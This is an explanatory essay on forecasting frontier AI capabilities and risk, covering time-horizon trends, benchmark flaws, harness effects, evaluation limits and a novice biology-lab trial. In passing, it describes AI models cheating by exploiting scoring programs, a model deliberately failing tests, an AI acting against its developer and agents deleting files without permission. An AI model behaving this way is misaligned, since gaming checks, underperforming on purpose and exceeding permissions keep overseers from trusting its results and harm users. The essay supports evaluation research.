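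Zhang and colleagues ran a similar analysis on their own data. Three factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores, but only the first clearly rose with compute. This suggests that compute mostly predicts general strength. If a dangerous skill depends heavily on one of the other factors, a forecast from compute could miss it even if it predicts the average benchmark well.

The statistics also don't show what a hidden factor means. Researchers may call one "reasoning" after seeing which benchmarks have large weights, but that name is their interpretation. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) instead rates how much each task demands of abilities such as reasoning and specialist knowledge, then estimates what level of each demand an AI system can meet. It claims that this approach both predicts and explains.

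For a single ability, the idea resembles

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s · (θ − d)))

where d is the level that the task demands, θ is the level at which the system succeeds half the time, and s is a steepness. Suppose a system's level for planning is 3 and a hacking task demands level 4. With s = 2, the system succeeds about 12% of the time. Evaluators can rate a new task before any system has tried it, while a hidden-factor model needs some scores on the new benchmark to estimate its weights.

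The claim that demand profiles explain a system's failures has some merit. An evaluator can rewrite a task so that it demands less planning and see whether the system now succeeds, which is the kind of intervention that Woodward's account of explanation requires. The evaluator then learns why the system fails on one task and not on another. But a demand profile isn't a mechanistic explanation, and a developer can't use it to work out which change in training would lower the system's planning level. Its usefulness also depends on whether the scales include every ability that matters for the danger in question.

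### Checks on a fitted predictor

Before the security staff rely on the forecast of 62 hacking tasks, a reviewer should ask the developer for several things.

- A written forecast that the developer fixes before training, with the tasks, tools, number of attempts and error range. OpenAI did part of this for GPT-4. Otherwise the developer can choose the most flattering version of the test afterwards.
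- A past test over the same distance. If the next model will use ten times the compute of any earlier one, the developer should hide every model within a factor of ten of the largest, refit the curve, and predict the hidden models. Hiding a random selection mostly tests whether the curve can fill gaps between known points.
- A comparison with simple rules, such as a flat line, or the assumption that the score will rise by as much as it did last time. A complicated method that barely beats these has learned little.
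- The forecasts from other formulas that fit the data about equally well. In the worked example these ran from 46 to 72, and an error range based on a single formula would ignore that spread.
- A plot for each group of tasks. An average can conceal some tasks that improve steadily and others that small models have never solved. For the latter, the developer should admit that the scores give no basis for a forecast.
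- Separate counts of outcomes above and below past error ranges. If all the misses of an 80% range are above it, the real score exceeds the range 20% of the time instead of 10%, and the developer underestimates the danger twice as often as it thinks.
- A list of what has changed since the developer trained the models behind the curve, such as data, training methods and tools. The developer should also say whether it controlled the training of those models or collected their results from elsewhere.
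- The result that would make the developer withdraw the forecast. For example, it could commit to strengthening security at once if the loss after 20% of training is lower than the curve allows.

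## Extrapolating the progress of the leading models over time

A government that wants to know what AI systems will be able to do next year can plot each leading model's results against its release date and extend the line. It usually can't extrapolate from compute or loss, because it can't see the companies' training plans. Forecasters who extend these lines mostly use the time horizon measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI.

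### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an AI model has a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

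METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do its tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. For some tasks METR has only an expert's estimate. It then gives an AI model suitable tools, runs it six times on each task, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

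P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

h₈₀ = h · 2^(−1.39 / β)

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR's report, as cited in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply a β of about 0.56. If the same curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

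The AI critic Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that the real weakness of these systems is reliability. This is a good objection if a company wants an AI system to guard its servers, but it matters much less for theft, since a thief can make many attempts. However, a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on each task. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts wouldn't have helped much on the tasks where it always failed.

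METR's last step is to plot the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale they lie close to a straight line, which means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals:

H(d) = H₀ · 2^(d / T)

where H₀ is the starting horizon, d is the number of days since then, and T is the doubling time. For models up to March 2025, METR found that this exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It rejected a logistic curve because the data showed no slowdown, and without one small changes in the data would move the curve's ceiling enormously. The line therefore can't tell anyone when the growth will stop.

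METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also looked at other kinds of task, such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, so a forecaster can't infer the horizon for hacking or biology from the trend for software tasks.

### How the fitting window changes the forecast

METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, and the doubling time depended heavily on how far back the fitted data went. A forecaster might start from 5 hours, roughly the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

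| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 34 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 86 hours |

After two years, the slowest trend gives 66 hours and the fastest about 1,470. The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's older task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would give 51 hours after a year instead of 86.

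Every choice of window has a drawback. A long window contains more models but includes training methods that nobody uses any more, while a short one may lead forecasters to mistake a few lucky releases for a new trend. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, when the slowest trend predicted a time horizon of about 6.5 hours and the fastest about 9. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR measured about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. That interval contains both predictions, so the release didn't settle which window to use.

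Some of the apparent speed-up may come from the tasks used to measure it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this easier range in 2023 and 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. A trend line that starts in either year includes this range, so it may overstate how fast horizons will grow on longer tasks.

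### Where the measure runs out

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Fitting the logistic curve requires tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and too few hard ones were left. The original estimates relied mostly on tasks that took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The set contained 19 longer software tasks, and Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can change the estimate substantially. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

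AI models sometimes cheat by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, so METR has people review suspicious runs and rescore them. The result depends on how they count the cheating. A model that solves a third of the long tasks honestly, cheats on a third and fails the rest has a success rate of 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluators drop those runs. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol three different horizons for this reason. A security team should probably look at the figure that counts cheating as success as well as the one that counts it as failure, because a model that finds a way around a scoring program has shown some of the skill the team is worried about.

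Critics also distrust the measurements of how long humans take to complete the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people working on unrealistic tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in those times could affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if all the times were wrong in the same direction, by about as much as one person's time differs from another's, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

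Both results make sense on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying all the times by 2.3 raises the whole line without changing its slope. It does change the predicted date on which models will reach a given horizon, by about five months, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings and the doubling time is 131 days. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, an error that would change the slope.

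METR tried to extend the measure in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), published on 20 November. It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Developers can train models intensively on tasks that a program can score, so the old trend line may describe those tasks well but be a poor guide to research that needs judgment.

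### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids human times altogether. Like the hidden-factor methods, it starts from a table of many models' scores on many benchmarks, though the table has large gaps because few models have taken every test. It gives each model a single factor, its capability C_m, and assumes that

score of model m on benchmark b ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b · (C_m − D_b)))

where D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together. Two models that never took the same test can still end up on one scale if a third model took both tests, much as a teacher can compare two pupils through a classmate who sat both exams. When models reach full marks on an old benchmark, Epoch AI can add a harder one and continue the same line.

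The drawback is that a point on the index has no meaning outside the index, whereas anyone can picture a five-hour task. Forecasters have therefore looked for a way to convert points into time horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a rise of 15 points a year would mean three doublings a year, or one every four months. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar conversion with Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

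That estimate lies well outside the range where anyone could check the conversion, because forecasters fitted the conversion to models whose time horizons METR could measure. Like any measure of general capability, the index can also miss a jump in hacking ability alone.

### How past forecasts did

Most of the well-known forecasts of these years were too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between roughly 15 and 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her forecast in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours. She doubted that METR, where she now works, could build tasks hard enough to measure a horizon that long.

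The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, first estimated that the length of cyberattack tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. It later revised this to 4.7 months, and new models then exceeded the revised trend. A planner would have expected task length to grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year using the first estimate and 5.9 using the second.

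Panels of experts did no better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on other questions) whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both groups gave it less than a 10% chance, but it happened in July 2025.

These forecasts all missed much the same acceleration, so their errors weren't independent and are closer to one surprise than to several. They don't prove that forecasters will always guess too low, but they are a reason to doubt the upper end of a forecaster's range.

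The best-known forecast that was too high is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In it, AI systems speed up AI research, so horizons grow faster than exponentially. In August 2025, commenters in tdo's thread compared it with the latest results. In the scenario, models score 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by the end of that month, but the best actual score was about 75%. The scenario's curve for the 80% horizon reached 4 hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5 was at 25 minutes, and one commenter thought an eightfold increase within the year was implausible. The commenter was right about 2025, but Naam gives 4 hours as the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, so the curve was only a few months early. The AI Futures Project later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of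 the predicted pace.

Naam makes a less favorable comparison, with the work that AI systems do inside the companies that build them. He estimates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The horizons converted from index scores are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of that gap arises because METR measures task length by the time taken by hired professionals who don't know the code, and an expert who does might be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave the converted horizons three or four times as long as Naam's estimates.

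Naam also argues that the internal horizon is growing far more slowly than the forecasts, and here the choice of success rate matters a great deal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two rates, placed at the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, gives these rough horizons:

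| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The agents got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. Each month's curve is fitted to only two success rates, and the 80% values lie far outside the task lengths those rates cover, but the calculation shows how people could look at the same company and disagree about whether progress is fast. A company deciding how much unsupervised work to give its agents should look at the 80% row, while the 50% row is more relevant to the risk of a theft.

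### Straight lines and their drivers

Horizons grew because companies spent more on compute, found better training methods and gave models better tools, but these trend lines include none of those causes and use the date as a proxy for them all. Supporters of straight lines see this as a strength, because a forecaster who models each cause has to estimate its size and its future, and every estimate adds error. A line needs only a starting point and a slope. Nelson's simple formulas beat a large model of the American economy in much the same way. The record also offers some support for the lines, since horizons kept growing exponentially after METR published the trend, and the misses came mostly from choosing too low a slope.

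Opponents answer that a trend line can't show when the trend will end. Marcus points out that METR's graph doesn't show what caused the gains, and he suspects that many recent ones came from tools such as code interpreters and checking programs rather than from larger models. If so, growth could slow once developers have added the useful tools.

A driver-based forecast breaks the slope into parts. In a very simple version,

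doublings per year = g + m · r

where g is the contribution of growing compute, r is the contribution of better methods at the normal pace of research, and m is how much faster than normal research is going. A doubling time of 131 days is about 2.8 doublings a year. Suppose that compute and research contribute half each (an invented split). Starting from 5 hours, the horizon after a year is 34 hours if nothing changes, 13 hours if compute stops growing, and 91 hours if AI systems double the speed of research. The straight line gives only the first of these. A legislator who is considering a limit on compute needs the second, because the limit would change one of the causes that the line takes for granted. But the answer depends on the split, and nobody knows the true one.

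A METR investigation published on 5 November 2026 came close to measuring m. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that scores on the company's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Its best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

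The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for what caused it. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Forecasters who reason about what drives progress should have been best placed to predict the speed-up, but their record is mixed. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. By Zvi's reading, the pace doubled several months earlier than *AI 2027* projected, so that scenario underestimated how much models would help research, although it had overestimated what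 they could do by the end of 2025. It identified an important driver in advance but misjudged how models' skill would affect research speed.

Anyone extrapolating only from public models would have had trouble seeing the change. Three of the models in METR's data were internal ones that Anthropic hadn't released. Zvi notes that without them, a forecaster could still defend the view that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. A government that relies on release dates is therefore extrapolating from models that may be months behind the ones a thief would want to steal.

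Extrapolating trends works least well for skills that AI systems don't have yet. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI systems can already do at a basic level. For other tasks there is no trend to extend, and people who try to predict progress tend to imagine a slightly better version of current systems. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which includes neither programming nor mathematics.

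Erdil instead starts from the human brain, which proves that a certain amount of computation is enough if the algorithm is good. He puts the brain's training compute at about 10²⁴ operations, which companies have already passed, so they lack the algorithm. Evolution can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵ operations to find one. If developers have used 10³⁰ so far, will use a thousand times as much by 2030, and are equally likely to succeed at each further tenfold increase up to 10⁴⁵, they will cover 3 of the 15 remaining steps by 2030. That gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

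This method can give an answer when there is no data for a trend line, but the answer depends on bounds that nobody can test. If the search needed at most 10³⁵ operations, the same calculation would give 3 steps out of 5, or 60%.

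## Whether a predicted score stands for a danger

The developer in the example is worried about what a thief could do with the model, but even a perfect forecast of its hacking score would predict only a test result. For harm to follow, the score must reflect a real capability, the capability must be useful to an attacker (or to the AI system itself, if it acts against its developer's wishes), and the attacker or system must cause damage with it. A model that can break into a bank's network does no damage if nobody tries to break in, or if the bank's staff notice within minutes and shut the intruder out.

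A more accurate score forecast may therefore hardly improve the estimate of harm. If harm is roughly a product of four factors, one for the score and one for each later step, and their errors are independent, then on a logarithmic scale

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄²

where σ is the typical error of the harm estimate and σ₁ to σ₄ are the typical errors of the factors. Say that the score forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.3 and the later steps by factors of 1.6, 2 and 3.2 (invented figures). The harm estimate is then typically off by a factor of 4.3. A flawless score forecast would reduce that to 4.2.

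### Stored answers and real skill

A program that only looks up answers in a table of the developer's 100 hacking tasks and their solutions would score 100 out of 100 but couldn't solve any other task. A brilliant hacker would get the same score, so a reviewer who sees only the score can't tell them apart. A score can also understate a system's skill, since a system that recognises the test tasks and fails them on purpose would score zero however skilled it is.

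Everyone rejects the idea that a frontier model is just a look-up table, but they rely on something besides the score to do so, such as knowing that the tasks were new. If experts wrote the tasks last week and kept them offline, the model can't have stored the solutions. The reviewer then only has to assume that the new tasks resemble what a thief would want done. That assumption is much safer, but no score on a finite set of tasks can remove the need for it.

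Something similar happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. The original programmers' fixes are also public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or word-for-word details of the task. Another sign was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required an option called "edit_only" that the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the option from a later version of the software.

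If researchers could look inside the network and tell which fixes a model recalls and which it works out, the developer would know which successes to expect on unfamiliar software. An easier, behavioural check is to test the model on new problems of the same difficulty. If it solves 80% of the published problems and 55% of the new ones, recall probably accounts for most of the difference.

For a safety decision, though, the developer shouldn't subtract the part of the score that comes from recall, because a model that has memorised a working attack on widely used software is dangerous to everyone who hasn't updated it. Recall and general skill put different targets at risk, so the developer needs to know about both.

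### Faulty tasks

A benchmark can also give a wrong score because its tasks are broken. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required function names or features that the problem description never mentioned.

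These percentages imply about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set. If none of them were solvable from the description, a model that relied only on skill could not score above about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so it was already close to this limit. A forecaster who fitted an S-shaped curve to these scores might have concluded that progress in programming was slowing, when in fact the models had few valid problems left to solve.

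OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then examined these and confirmed 200 as broken, while a separate team of engineers counted 249.

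The faults in SWE-bench Pro distort scores in both directions. Overly strict tests and unclear or misleading instructions make a model appear weaker than it is, while tests that check too little make it appear stronger by letting incomplete solutions pass. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Only about 70% of the tasks are valid, so even if a model with the top score solved all of those, it must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Readers can't tell from the total score whether it guessed what the tests required, remembered the original code, or submitted incomplete work that the tests didn't catch.

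A forecasting model fitted to scores from a faulty test may predict the next AI system's score very well, because that system will take the same test. Checks of forecast accuracy therefore can't detect the fault, so somebody has to read the test's tasks to find it.

### The same model with 62.7% and 99.9%

To test a model as an agent, evaluators need a harness, which is the software that passes the task to the model, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. The choice of harness can change a model's score substantially. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

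With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories. The table gives some of the scores at different levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
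|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort, and the Adapter runs were also cheaper. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long history, so the model kept having to work out the game again. Changing these two settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that the effect is large.

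A trend line can mislead when its scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so about 37 points of the apparent 92-point rise came from changing the harness.

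The right score depends on the decision. A forecaster who wants to know how fast models are improving should keep the harness fixed, while a security team should care about the best harness a thief could build. A forecast based on past scores from a fixed, simple harness can accurately predict the next score on that harness and still badly underestimate what a thief could achieve with a better one.

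### Lower bounds and undeclared assumptions

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that evaluations can establish a lower limit on what an AI system can do, but not an upper limit. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in one hacking benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100%, or 20 times the original score, when it could try repeatedly.

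Even the lower bound is uncertain, because the system may have memorized the answer. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that success in one setting may not carry over to another.

Their claim about upper limits is right if it means that a failed test proves nothing. It would be too strong to conclude that a failed test is no evidence at all. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and their methods would reveal the skill nine times out of ten if it were there. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

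0.30 × 0.10 / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70) ≈ 4%

The weak point is the nine-in-ten detection rate. Evaluators could estimate it by hiding a known skill in a model and asking another team to find it, but this would not cover future methods of drawing out a skill. If the true rate is 50%, the chance falls only to about 18%.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can in principle assess misuse if they are better than attackers at getting a model to do dangerous work. For instance, evaluators may be able to fine-tune the model for hacking, while the public can only send it requests. But a thief who has copied the weights can fine-tune the model too, so the developer in the example can't count on this advantage.

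In *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), they propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. For an existing model, the developer would have to defend three main assumptions:

- The evaluators have considered every important way in which someone could use the model to cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real, dangerous task.
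- The evaluators have brought out the model's full ability, or at least as much of it as an attacker could.

A forecast needs more assumptions. Developers often watch for "precursor" skills, which they expect a model to acquire before the dangerous one. They have to assume that the precursor must come first, that the gap in time and compute will be large enough for someone to notice it, and that they are tracking every change that could make the next model more capable. For example, they might treat simple hacking as a precursor to cyberattacks on power stations. If a new training method produced both skills at once, the warning would come too late.

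Barnett and Thiergart would halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. They think many of these assumptions can't be justified at present, especially for systems that act on their own, so this rule would stop much of frontier AI development. Someone who finds that too drastic could still require developers to declare their assumptions. A security team that reads "we assume that thieves will use the same tools as our evaluators" knows what to challenge, which it couldn't tell from the number 62 alone.

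### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Researchers must test a capability with people to see whether it is useful to an attacker. They have done this most thoroughly in biology, where the fear is that AI models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

The models' test scores were alarming. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%, according to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices work on difficult biology questions at a computer, for up to 13 hours in the longest tasks. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models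 alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this help carried over to physical work. They randomly gave 77 of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to the leading models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone through tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

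Four of the people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of those without (6.6%). The models gave no detectable advantage on the main measure, although similar models had roughly quadrupled accuracy on the computer tasks.

The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, but with so few successes, the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result substantially. Hong and colleagues therefore also used a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data, to combine the results of all five tasks. It estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with a slight disadvantage, no effect, or more than twice the success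 rate. People with AI models also got further through the work, leading the other group at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

The trial was still informative, because experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI models and 12% without. A standard calculation from the published counts puts the difference between the groups at about −10 to +7 percentage points (95% interval), which excludes the predicted 15. But the trial's interval for the ratio of the success rates includes the predicted 2.25. Forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but we can't tell from the trial whether they also overestimated how much AI multiplies the success rate.

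### Why the help did not carry over

The participants used models from mid-2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on the virology test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Whether the trial's result applies to these newer models depends on what limited the novices.

One theory is that laboratory work requires manual skill and judgement that people can't learn from text. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the skills needed for complex procedures one of the main barriers for novices. The trial offers some support for this theory, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If so, a model that gives better written advice may not help novices much more.

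Another theory is that the models gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues found that models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models were frequently wrong, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was the main obstacle, the trial probably understates what novices could do today. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They work for SecureBio, which developed the virology test and took part in the reanalysis, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

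An explanation is useful here because it helps a forecaster adjust an old result for a new model. Researchers got this explanation by reading conversations, and it covers what went wrong as people sought advice and applied it in the lab. A complete account of how o3 stores its knowledge of virology would not have revealed how often a novice contaminates a cell culture.

Even reading conversations can't replace another trial, because better advice should help, but nobody can calculate from its accuracy how many more people would succeed. Hong and colleagues say their result isn't a suitable worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools and more practised users could all increase the effect. But the trial also left out some obstacles that would make real success rarer, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory.

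Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, proposes in a post for METR (2026) that researchers run such trials about every six months and use them to check the benchmarks that companies rely on in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, so money isn't the main obstacle. Finding people who can run a trial is harder than funding one, and four new frontier models came out while this one was under way. One trial gives only a single data point, but with several, a forecaster could fit a curve that predicts novices' success from test scores and check it on trials not used to fit it.

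The developer worried about hacking could commission a similar experiment, in which people with modest skills attack a copy of a company's network with and without the model. The result would still leave the last step to harm. If N people attempt a real attack, with success rates p₁ with the model and p₀ without it, the number of additional successful attacks is

N · (p₁ − p₀)

An advantage of 5 percentage points means one more successful attack if 20 people try, and 50 more if 1,000 do. The experiment estimates this advantage, p₁ − p₀. The developer has to ask people who study criminals and their targets about N, the number of people who would try, and about the damage each attack would do.

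## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

To assess the risk from theft, a developer mostly has to forecast what the model can do, because the thief decides what to use it for. If the developer also releases the model as an agent that works on customers' computers, the developer has to forecast the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, when nobody asks it to cause harm. A model may be able to delete a customer's files and still almost never do it without permission.

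To show that a capability exists, evaluators need only a few successes, so they push the model as hard as they can. A propensity is a rate, and it depends on the situation. If w(s) is the share of uses in which situation s arises, and r(s) is how often the model misbehaves in that situation, then

rate of misbehaviour = Σ w(s) · r(s)

Suppose an agent deletes files without asking in 1% of sessions where it lacks a permission it needs, and in 0.01% of other sessions (invented figures). If half the test sessions involve a missing permission, the rate in tests is about 0.5%. If only 2% of customers' sessions do, the rate in use is about 0.03%, roughly 17 times lower. Evaluators who used the test rate as their forecast would be wrong, even though they measured both situations correctly, because missing permissions were more common in the tests than in use.

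### A clean record and ten million uses

Suppose the developer runs 10,000 independent tests and the model never misbehaves. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, customers who use the model 10 million times would see about 3,000 failures.

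N clean tests give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/N. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses, the developer would need 30 million clean tests. The tests also have to be independent. If the 10,000 tests are 100 scenarios with 100 slightly different wordings each, and the wording hardly affects the result, they give little more information than 100 tests, and the bound is close to 3%.

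### Extrapolating from near misses

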